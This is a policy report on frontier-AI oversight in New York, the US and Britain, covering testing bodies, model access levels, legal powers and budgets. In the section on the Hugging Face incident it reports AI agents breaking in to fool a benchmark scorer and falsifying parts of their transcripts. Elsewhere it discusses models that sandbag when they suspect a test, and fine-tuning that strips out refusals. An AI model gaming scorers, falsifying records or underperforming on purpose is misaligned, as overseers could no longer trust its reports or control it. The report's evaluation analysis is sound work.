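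On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will sue over violations of the RAISE Act, propose new policies and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will also enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users or to children, and on intimate images made with AI. Those subjects produce identifiable victims and complaints, so they could easily take up most of a small unit's time. James was still hiring when she announced the unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

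The RAISE Act does not mention the center. The center cannot demand documents or impose fines, and its findings will have legal effect only if DIGIT or the attorney general acts on them. This separation of technical knowledge from legal powers can work if all three share what they know.

The act may restrict what DIGIT can share with the center. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", but it must limit access to the internal-use reports to authorized staff. Binghamton could plausibly qualify as a governmental entity because it is part of the state university, but the center's two interim directors work for private universities. DIGIT might therefore have to withhold from them the summaries that would be most useful for deciding what to test.

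Sharing reports with other states could be easier. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that New York send those states confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A written agreement letting named researchers at the center read DIGIT's reports would be an early sign that New York's three offices are working together.

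### The RAISE Act 2.0 bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill at the end of October 2026. The RAISE Act 2.0, Senate bill S10731, would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. This spending test would cover a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything, which counts as small under the current act's revenue test.

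According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), independent, state-licensed "frontier examiners" would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, including whether they were using models to speed up the development of later ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in the automation of research. DIGIT could limit the computing power a company used for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities and to restrict a model's release in New York.

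Companies would also have to assess their risks every 90 days, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. The maximum penalties would become $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

Gounardes says the bill is needed because recent incidents have shown that the companies can't regulate themselves. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now depend on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who risk their careers by speaking out. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said, outside investigators had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. He wants examiners with enough technical background that companies cannot "run circles around them".

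There is a good case for examiners because the present act relies on companies' accounts of their own work. StateScoop's description suggests that examiners would mainly judge a company's practices and assessments, and might not run tests themselves. If they found that a company had tested its model carelessly, someone else might still need to test it properly. The center could help with that, though the published accounts of the bill give it no role.

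Reason Foundation complained that the 2025 bill moved too much power from the legislature to officials, and that complaint applies more strongly to the new bill. Deciding that a limit on computing is "necessary" requires judging risks that experts disagree about, and a wrong decision could cost a company billions of dollars. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports laws like the present RAISE Act. Bailey considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A supporter of RAISE 2.0 could agree and still argue that further regulation should follow.

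The computing limit also poses a practical difficulty because developers can train models in data centers in other states. If New York ordered a company to train more slowly in Texas, the company would surely argue that the state was unconstitutionally regulating business outside its borders. A court order restricting a model's release in New York would be easier to defend but would do little about a risk that arises during development.

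On November 2 the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. The legislative term ends with the year, so unless both houses pass the bill in December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January with a new number. Hochul's support would then matter more than the bill's position in committee. In late November she signed a law against toys with AI chatbots, as Wilson reported, but she has not committed to licensed examiners or to limits on computing. In 2025 she signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to weaken it.

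### The federal government's indirect power

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, but the federal government once required developers to report some information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

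In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could get the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

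Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to other countries or to foreign nationals. Although Congress did not design them as a safety check on products sold at home, a restriction on serving foreigners can make it impractical to offer a model at all, because developers have customers all over the world.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an article from Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the result is licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive, at least about the companies' incentives. A developer that considers refusing early access knows that the department that oversees CAISI has already taken two of a competitor's models off the market, so it may well volunteer its model without a government order.

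The arrangement otherwise falls short of a license. Under a licensing law, companies would know what they had to show, how long a decision could take and where they could appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model reached the market because it passed a test, because nobody tested it, or because its developer was on good terms with the White House. Of the governments behind the three testing bodies, the federal government has the strongest power over releases, but its procedure for using that power is the least public.

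CAISI's agreements are more valuable to companies if cooperation protects them from sudden export controls. But if companies come to think that a bad test result could lead to a forced withdrawal, they have a reason to share as little as they can while still appearing cooperative. The first sign would be companies giving CAISI later or narrower access.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI appears to have no statutory power, so a developer that declines to give it a model breaks no law. Other British regulators can demand information for their own purposes, as the Information Commissioner can when investigating the use of personal data. But they cannot use those powers to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon.

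In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. British testers have had to rely on their skill and reputation, and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to show that it is complying, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can ask for access through the company's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company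 with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

A legal right of access to a model does not guarantee a good test of it. The European Commission needs staff who can draw out a model's full capabilities, and a company that resents the inspection can supply only what the law requires. UK AISI has to ask developers for access, but engineers who have agreed to help a tester will often explain how to get the best performance from the model. The EU's advantage is greatest when a developer refuses access. None of the three testing bodies has legal recourse in that case, except that CAISI's parent department can threaten to use export controls.

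### Federal attempts to override state laws

New York's powers also depend on federal law, because Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In 2025 the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's main tax and spending law, originally included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general of both parties had campaigned against it, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*.

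Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state, but only a court or Congress can set the state's law aside, so StateScoop overstates the order when it describes it as "banning states from enforcing" their AI laws. DWT wrote in 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. In its later National Policy Framework for AI, the administration also asked for preemption of state laws on AI development, which would presumably cover the RAISE Act.

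The Great American AI Act, the current proposal in Congress, would override state AI laws and authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing body. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject it. As of November 18 it was still a discussion draft, and its drafters planned to split it into several bills after hearing comments. The RAISE Act therefore remained on course to take effect on schedule.

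The White House argues for a single national rule on the grounds that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American companies in a global race, and that the strictest states should not set policy for everyone. The second point has some force. A developer can't sensibly train one model for New York and another for Ohio, so a strict rule in one large state can affect customers in every state. National security is also a federal responsibility, and several of the risks covered by the RAISE Act are national security risks.

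Most supporters of state laws do not dispute that a good federal law would be better. "I think in many ways AI policy should be at the federal level," Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, told WXXI News in 2025. But he said the federal government had done nothing and that states could try things out in the meantime. Attorney General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina made the same complaint about Congress when he helped start an AI task force of state attorneys general. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

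Under current law, the states have the stronger argument. New York and California use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and much of the same wording. A company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports also meets California's. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule if one is created. The patchwork would become a real burden if states began to require their own inspections. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials in September to speed up a system of independent safety audits, and RAISE 2.0 would add licensed examiners in New York. A developer might then have to satisfy two sets of inspectors who disagreed about the same model.

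Preemption would hurt DIGIT and the attorney general's unit much more than the center. If Congress preempted the RAISE Act or a court struck it down, New York would lose the incident reports, the quarterly summaries and the penalties. The center could still test any model it could download, buy access to or persuade a developer to share, because it does not need authority under the act to do so.

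## Getting access to models and company information

How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on how much of it the developer lets them use or inspect, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time separately. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, a team with a month but no technical documents may spend most of that time working out how the safeguards work together.

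### From the public product to the training records

The most limited form of access is an ordinary customer account. With one, a tester can find out what the public gets from a chatbot, including how often it refuses dangerous requests. However, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the tester cannot tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or its filters are hiding it. Usage limits may also keep the sample too small to be meaningful. For example, showing that a harmful behavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 conversations without a single case. An account limited to 100 conversations a day would need a month, and the developer may have changed the model by then.

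An application programming interface (API) lets the tester's software send requests to the model. The tester can run thousands of tasks, attach tools and usually choose a dated version of the model so that others can repeat the test. This is enough to find out what a competent customer could build with the model. But the developer's safeguards are still on, so a low score on dangerous tasks may reflect the safeguards more than the model's ability.

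To measure the ability itself, the tester needs an interface with reduced safeguards. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing, and can switch off the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The tester then learns roughly what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. Running the same requests with each safeguard on and off also shows how much protection each one adds. The tester still can't see why the model failed particular tasks.

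Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. With the full text, a tester can distinguish a real limit on the model's ability from a refusal or a deliberate failure. If an agent gives up on a network exercise after writing that it looks like a test and that a high score might cause trouble, its score doesn't measure its ability. Reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate failure is weaker evidence, because a model's answer can depend on things it never wrote down.

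Grey-box access, the next level, lets the tester see some of the model's internal quantities, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the chance that the model will produce exactly that sentence. If the chance of one particular dangerous answer is 1 in 10,000, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). A product that handles a million such requests a day would give that answer about 100 times. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate the risk without waiting for the answer to appear, but only for the wordings they think to check.

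White-box access also lets testers see all of the model's internal activity and train it further. Further training can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not reveal, and internal activity may show that a model recognizes it is being tested even when its output doesn't mention this. Testers can't learn from either how the model developed these traits.

The tester needs the training records to check whether the test tasks were in the training data and whether the developer trained the model on scenarios much like the safety test. If so, good behavior on the test may not extend to other situations. The developer's internal test results can also show whether its published report left out a bad result. But records cannot show for certain how a model will behave in untested situations, and the tester usually has to trust that the developer has handed over all the records.

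Charnock and colleagues group these possibilities into three standard levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for step changes in ability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the test.

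In practice, they write, outside evaluators often get black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks.

Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture to a competitor, and a helpful-only version could help a dishonest evaluator carry out an attack. Company staff also have to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts, document rooms and a single liaison officer, as companies in other industries do. They also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside tests. This second argument is weaker because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow tests, which provide little evidence about whether they would gain from deep ones.

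The time allowed for testing before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. In the invented example of 50 computer-security tasks, the agent's score more than doubled after the team read the logs of 36 failures and reran everything. A team with only four days might have had to report the first score.

### What CAISI and UK AISI get

Both national institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The table gives what was public about access at the start of December 2026.

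| | CAISI | UK AISI | New York center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with a public agreement | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None |
| Models before release | Yes | Yes | No known arrangement |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Frequently | In some tests | Only by altering open-weight models itself |
| Guaranteed time before release | None published | None published | None |
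| Legal duty on developers to continue | None known | None known | None |

The US agreements began in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with three more companies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. By that date, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

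Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, so it often has deeper access than an ordinary customer. Experts from other federal agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Classified testing matters most for weapons, because a question that would show whether a model understands a secret step in building one may itself be secret, and a tester can't send it through a company's ordinary servers.

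NIST's announcement does not mention access to weights, internal activity or training records. It also gives no minimum time for a test, no rules on what CAISI must keep confidential, and no procedure for a company that wants to withdraw. The June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary window of up to 30 days, which could be as short as one day.

A company can therefore presumably stop supplying models to CAISI without breaking a contract, although the Commerce Department's use of export controls makes that risky. The UK institute has no such threat to rely on. The British government's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025, are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with the institute in December 2025.

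The UK institute has had deep access to companies' safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the institute helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Anthropic described similar arrangements with both the UK and US institutes, including access to the scores its filters assigned to individual requests. These scores let testers tell whether a reworded request came close to getting past the filters, instead of guessing from a series of refusals.

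Time with the models has been harder to get. As Charnock and colleagues note, the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, despite being part of a national government. Apollo Research, a private testing organization, also had less than a week. A developer's report that merely names an institute as a tester is weak evidence of a thorough test. The two institutes could make limited access much easier to spot by stating in each report how many days they had, which version they received and what they asked for but didn't get.

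Private auditors may soon see more than either national institute. On December 3, 2026, the White House published pledges by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor who could read training records and internal test results might find problems that can't be detected through a model's interface. But the company chooses and hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest if the findings are bad.

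### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case of outsiders working inside an AI developer is an investigation, not a pre-release test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in three researchers. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

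OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The researchers were not to examine earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's handling of the affair. Within those limits, OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. It also let them run far more queries than usual.

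The reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. According to the AI news site The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already generate the hidden strings that counted as proof of success. But they wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a string in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. Nobody could have learned this by buying access to the model and asking it questions.

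The researchers also needed more time than OpenAI first planned. The first visit lasted two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts, after the researchers had noted gaps. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which recurred throughout the messages, was the name of an agent and not, as they had thought, a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. The mistake mattered because PHASEONE had coordinated much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

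Six days was still too little time for three people to read everything, since each would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record by making it look as though it had run a different command. The falsifications they found were small, but they show why a tester may need an independent way to check even complete logs.

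METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the researchers' private report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

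METR also depends on companies to invite it again. The researchers acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from letting investigators in affected their judgment in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Federal air-crash investigators don't have this problem because they don't need an airline's invitation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Invitations would then be more regular but still voluntary.

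The case is fairly encouraging for New York. Three people without government backing corrected an important part of a leading developer's account. A university center could do the same kind of work if a developer gave it access.

### What the New York center can get

No agreement between the center and a developer appears to be public. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* and Spangler report plans for independent testing without naming a company that has agreed to supply a model. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research*, a page from before the launch, mentions research partnerships "across SUNY and the state" but none with a developer. An agreement may exist privately, but until one is public, it is safest to assume the center has the same access as any other university.

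The center can buy access to commercial models through their APIs, which is enough for a good deal of testing. But developers' terms generally forbid customers to get around safeguards or to seek help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a serious test of safeguards involves doing both. A developer may therefore mistake the center's account for an attacker's and suspend it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. The center could ask each developer for such a promise in writing before it starts, which would be a much smaller request than asking for an unreleased model.

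Some developers also run programs for outside researchers. These often provide free credits for the ordinary interface, which save researchers money but don't give them deeper access. Programs that relax restrictions for approved security researchers are more useful, but the developer decides who qualifies and can reverse that decision.

Open-weight models give the center almost everything else. Its researchers can study the models' internal activity, train them further to remove their refusals, and take as long as they like. They usually cannot see the training records, because developers that publish weights seldom publish all the training data. The results apply only to those models. A method that exposes a hidden ability in an open-weight model might work on a closed one, but the center could not check without the cooperation of the closed model's developer.

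To test closed models before release, the center would have to persuade developers to share them. New York law helps a little, because the RAISE Act does not count sharing a model for evaluation as deployment. But the New York State Senate's text requires that evaluating or developing the model be the "primary purpose." The center also plans scientific work in medicine and infrastructure, and if its researchers used an unreleased model mainly to look for new drugs, the exclusion would probably not apply.

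A cautious developer would object that the center's scientists are spread over many campuses, so a model or a confidential document could leak from many places. It might also expect a request from California if it agreed to New York's. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, raised a similar objection about countries in 2024, when he told Politico that companies could not be expected to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction.

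Public-records law is another obstacle. The RAISE Act exempts the reports that developers file with DIGIT from disclosure, even after DIGIT passes them to another governmental entity, but it does not mention material that a developer gives directly to the center. Binghamton is a public university subject to New York's Freedom of Information Law, so the developer would have to rely on that law's general exception for trade secrets and commercially damaging information. That exception is strong, but a company's lawyers would prefer a specific guarantee. Keeping the documents at Columbia might not avoid the problem, since the law also covers records that someone else holds for a state agency.

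The center could answer most of these objections by asking for less. It might name a team of five, have them work on the developer's own computers, and show the developer its report before publication so the company could remove trade secrets. It should not let the developer approve the conclusions. If the center publishes these terms, as METR did, readers can judge how much independence it gave up. A center that is losing access might publish only on open-weight models, or stop covering a developer after an unfavorable report. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the developer had cut off access or the center had changed its interests, unless the center routinely reported refusals and suspensions.

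### Whether the center may read confidential filings

The center might also learn about models from the confidential reports that developers must file with DIGIT starting in January 2027. The RAISE Act allows "other governmental entities" to receive these reports but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether the center qualifies. Binghamton has a reasonable claim to be one, but Columbia, Cornell and the other private universities in the network have a much weaker claim.

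The New York State Senate's text limits access to authorized personnel only for reports on internal use, so reports of critical safety incidents should be easier to share. The act also directs DIGIT to consider sending reports to the attorney general, but includes no such instruction about the center.

The act does not require the authorized personnel to be state employees, so DIGIT might be able to get around the problem of private employers by appointing a few of the center's researchers as its own advisers, binding them to secrecy, and letting them read the reports on its premises. In deciding whether to pass on a report, DIGIT may also consider the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities". The phrase "or other entities" suggests that legislators expected some contact with bodies outside government, but it does not clearly permit DIGIT to send them a report.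 A short rule from DIGIT, or a sentence added to the act, would settle the matter better than relying on an interpretation of the current wording.

DIGIT could also ask the center for help without sharing anything confidential. For example, if three developers reported that their agents were getting around monitoring, DIGIT could ask how to test for that behavior in general. But the researchers would lack the details that would help them most.

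Even with full access to the filings, the center could not check whether a developer's assessment of internal use was correct. The developer sends DIGIT only a summary of that assessment, not the model, the transcripts or the test results. From the summary, the center could judge whether the assessment seemed careful and suggest questions for DIGIT to ask.

### Models that developers do not release

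A model can cause harm outside the company even if the developer never sells it. The experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model that METR describes as highly persistent. Customers could not buy access to the internal model, so even a thorough test of OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

CAISI is better placed than the New York center to test unreleased models, since it has already evaluated some. But an agreement that promises access before release would not require a test of a model the company has no plans to release, even if the company used it for months to write code and do research. To cover such models, an agreement would need a different trigger, such as the end of training or the first large-scale use inside the company.

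New York's public disclosure rules have the same weakness, because the RAISE Act requires transparency reports only when a developer deploys a model. If a developer never deploys a model, the state might have only the confidential summary.

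## Staff, money and computing

The UK institute is by far the largest of the three bodies. The table gives the latest public figures as of early December 2026, with the date of each.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | New York center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical staff | More than 100 technical staff, full-time share unknown (October 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Affiliated researchers | Unknown | Unknown | More than 80, based at their own institutions (November 2026) |
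| Annual budget | About $80 million, implied by a press comparison (November 2026) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Unknown; $55 million in one-time commitments (January 2026) |
| Computing | "Substantial," amount unknown (October 2026) | Unknown | Shared use of Empire AI (November 2026) |
| Leadership | Interim director (June 2026) | Acting director (July 2026) | Two interim co-directors (November 2026) |
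| Clearances | Number of cleared staff unknown | Can test in classified settings (May 2026); number of cleared staff unknown | Unknown |

The British staff figure comes from the AI Security Institute's website. It covers all technical staff, including people who research safeguards or build software, so the number who test models is smaller. CAISI does not seem to publish a staff count, though ABC News calls it "tiny."

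ABC News also reports that CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so the table gives the UK institute $80 million. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises the UK institute an additional £120 million but doesn't say over how many years. That would be £40 million a year over three years, or £24 million a year over five. The same package mentions up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is for a new biosecurity laboratory, not the institute.

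CAISI's budget could also grow. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. At $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of what the UK institute has now.

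New York cannot grant the security clearances that classified tests require, because a federal agency has to sponsor each person who needs one. Some of the center's researchers may already hold clearances through defense work at their universities, but they would still need a federal agency to provide the classified material and a secure place to use it. The center would therefore probably do better to leave classified tests to CAISI.

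### What "more than 80 researchers" means

The center's more than 80 researchers will stay at their home institutions, Newsroom America reported, and most of them presumably have other work there. So although they number nearly as many as the UK institute's staff, they are not an equivalent workforce. The launch coverage does not include how many hours they have promised or whether the center will pay them.

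If 80 researchers each gave the center half a day a week, their combined time would equal that of eight full-time employees, but they would get less testing done. When an agent fails 36 tasks, someone has to read the logs, fix the set-up and run the tests again, preferably the next day. That is hard to arrange among 80 people who are free on different afternoons.

The network would be more useful for advice. A chemist could spend an hour checking whether a model's answer about a synthesis would work, and a hardware specialist could find the flaw in a badly designed task. Even a staff of 100 can't cover every discipline. A sensible arrangement would be a small team of full-time testers who call on the 80 for specialist help, but the state has not announced such a team.

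The center's interim co-directors, Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing, are computer scientists with long experience running research organizations, and they can probably persuade good people to join. But both also have large jobs at their own universities, so they are less likely to have time to decide which of two models to test first or to chase a late report.

The center will therefore depend heavily on recruiting. In January, Pipe Dream reported that SUNY and the university would begin searching for faculty and staff, and in November the state was still planning a national recruiting effort. Universities usually hire professors about a year ahead, so most of those recruited this winter would start around September 2027, but the center could hire engineers for testing on ordinary staff contracts within a few months.

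### The $55 million

Donors led by Tom Secunda gave $30 million of the center's announced funding, and the state committed the other $25 million. Sources describe the state's share differently. *Binghamton University Lands Record $55 Million Commitment* (Chowdhry, 2026) called it a capital investment from Hochul and the legislature, while Pipe Dream attributed the capital investment to SUNY. Politico, as quoted by Slashdot, described a "research investment" from both SUNY and the state.

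These descriptions almost certainly refer to the same $25 million. In a January 30 announcement about Empire AI, SUNY (2026) called it a "research capital investment," which fits all the other accounts because the state would provide the money and SUNY would spend it on research facilities. Adding the figures from different articles would count the money twice.

The $25 million is capital funding, which governments normally spend on buildings and equipment, not salaries. The center could use it for premises, since the university planned to find it a temporary location over the summer and a permanent home later. But if the usual restriction applies, the money cannot be used to pay testers.

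It is unclear from public accounts whether the university can spend all $30 million of the gift or must invest it and spend only the income. Universities that invest a gift permanently often spend 4% to 5% of its value each year, which here would be $1.2 million to $1.5 million. If the university instead spent the gift evenly over ten years, the center would have $3 million a year from it.

The state will also provide yearly operating money, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, which mentions "state operating and capital support" in addition to an "initial" $25 million. It gives no amount for this support, but the governor's next budget proposal, due by February 1, 2027, may. A budget line for the center's operating costs would be better evidence of a lasting testing program than another large gift, because the center must pay salaries every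 year.

### What Empire AI's machines can do

Empire AI's supercomputer is at the University at Buffalo. A consortium of ten universities and research institutions runs it, with more than $500 million in public and private funding. In January, Hochul proposed a new machine, Empire AI Beta, that would expand Empire AI to 11 times its former scale, according to SUNY. In August, SUNY quoted Secunda, Empire AI's board chair, describing infrastructure built "by researchers and for researchers."

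The machines suit open-weight models well. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights. If each AI chip has 180 gigabytes, the center needs at least six chips to hold the model and would probably use a server with eight. The researchers could then run thousands of tests and record the model's internal activity without paying the developer a fee, though the center would still have to pay for electricity and staff.

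Training the model further takes more memory. Common methods of retraining every parameter need about 16 bytes for each one, or 16,000 gigabytes in this example, which would fill about 90 chips. Lighter methods train a small set of added parameters and need far fewer chips. They are often enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which is the change a capability tester most needs to make.

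The center could not run a closed model itself, however much computing it had, because the developer keeps the weights. Empire AI could still help with other parts of such a test, such as running the simulated networks that an agent attacks or sorting through the agent's logs. Running untrusted agents on a shared machine would require careful isolation.

The center also has to share Empire AI with researchers in medicine, climate and other fields. In January, Binghamton alone had 10 approved projects on the earlier machine, according to Chowdhry. Researchers usually have to apply for time on academic supercomputers, often months ahead, but a developer might publish a new model's weights with no warning. The center needs either a reserved share of the machine or priority over other users, and neither appears in the public accounts.

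The national institutes' resources are no easier to assess. The UK institute mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" on its website but gives no figures. In 2023 the British government promised the institute priority access to a national network of research supercomputers. New York's center has no similar promise. CAISI's computing resources are unknown.

### What a year of testing might cost

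Testing closed models means paying for every request, and AI agents make many requests. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If the center's 80 researchers each used that much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be $48 million. Even if the center could spend its entire $55 million on AI, the money would last less than 14 months.

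The network will probably spend less than that, because its 80 researchers are not full-time testers. If each gave the center half a day a week, the total at the same rate would be $4.8 million. OpenAI's researchers also hand much of their daily work to AI agents, and the company doesn't have to pay list prices for its own models. Some of the center's work will use open-weight models on Empire AI, and developers may give the center free credits for the rest.

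Short, intensive testing can still cost far more per person. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents this summer accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, as much as OpenAI's median researcher uses in 167 days.

A small testing team would be much cheaper than the whole network. The figures here are invented, except for the 50 tasks, which come from the earlier example. Ten full-time people test six closed models a year. Each model tries each of the 50 tasks ten times, at $40 an attempt, so a complete run costs $20,000. The team needs five runs per model to improve the set-up and check the result, which cost $100,000 per model and $600,000 for the year. Each person also uses $400 of AI a day to write code and read logs, which adds $1 million. Salaries and benefits average $250,000 a person, or $2.5 million for the team. The total is $4.1 million a year.

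Salaries are the largest item, as is usual for a team that runs moderately sized tests, but harder tasks could change that. If an agent worked for days and used $1,000 worth of AI on each attempt, the five runs would cost $2.5 million per model, and the team could afford to test only one or two models this way.

The team would cost $4.1 million a year, so the $30 million gift would support it for about seven years if the center spent nothing on anything else. The income from investing the gift would not even cover the ten salaries. New York could afford a testing team of this size, but probably only with regular operating money from the state.

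CAISI has a similar problem on a larger scale. At OpenAI's median rate, one person's AI use costs $600,000 a year. CAISI's budget would pay for fewer than 17 people's use, with nothing left for their salaries. Free access from developers is therefore very important to CAISI, which makes it harder for CAISI to risk a dispute with them.

### Pay, secondments and turnover

None of the three bodies can match what AI companies pay. Leading developers commonly advertise salaries of more than $300,000 for experienced researchers, excluding stock. The highest ordinary federal salary is just under $200,000. In 2025, the UK institute advertised that most of its offers for technical jobs were between £65,000 and £145,000.

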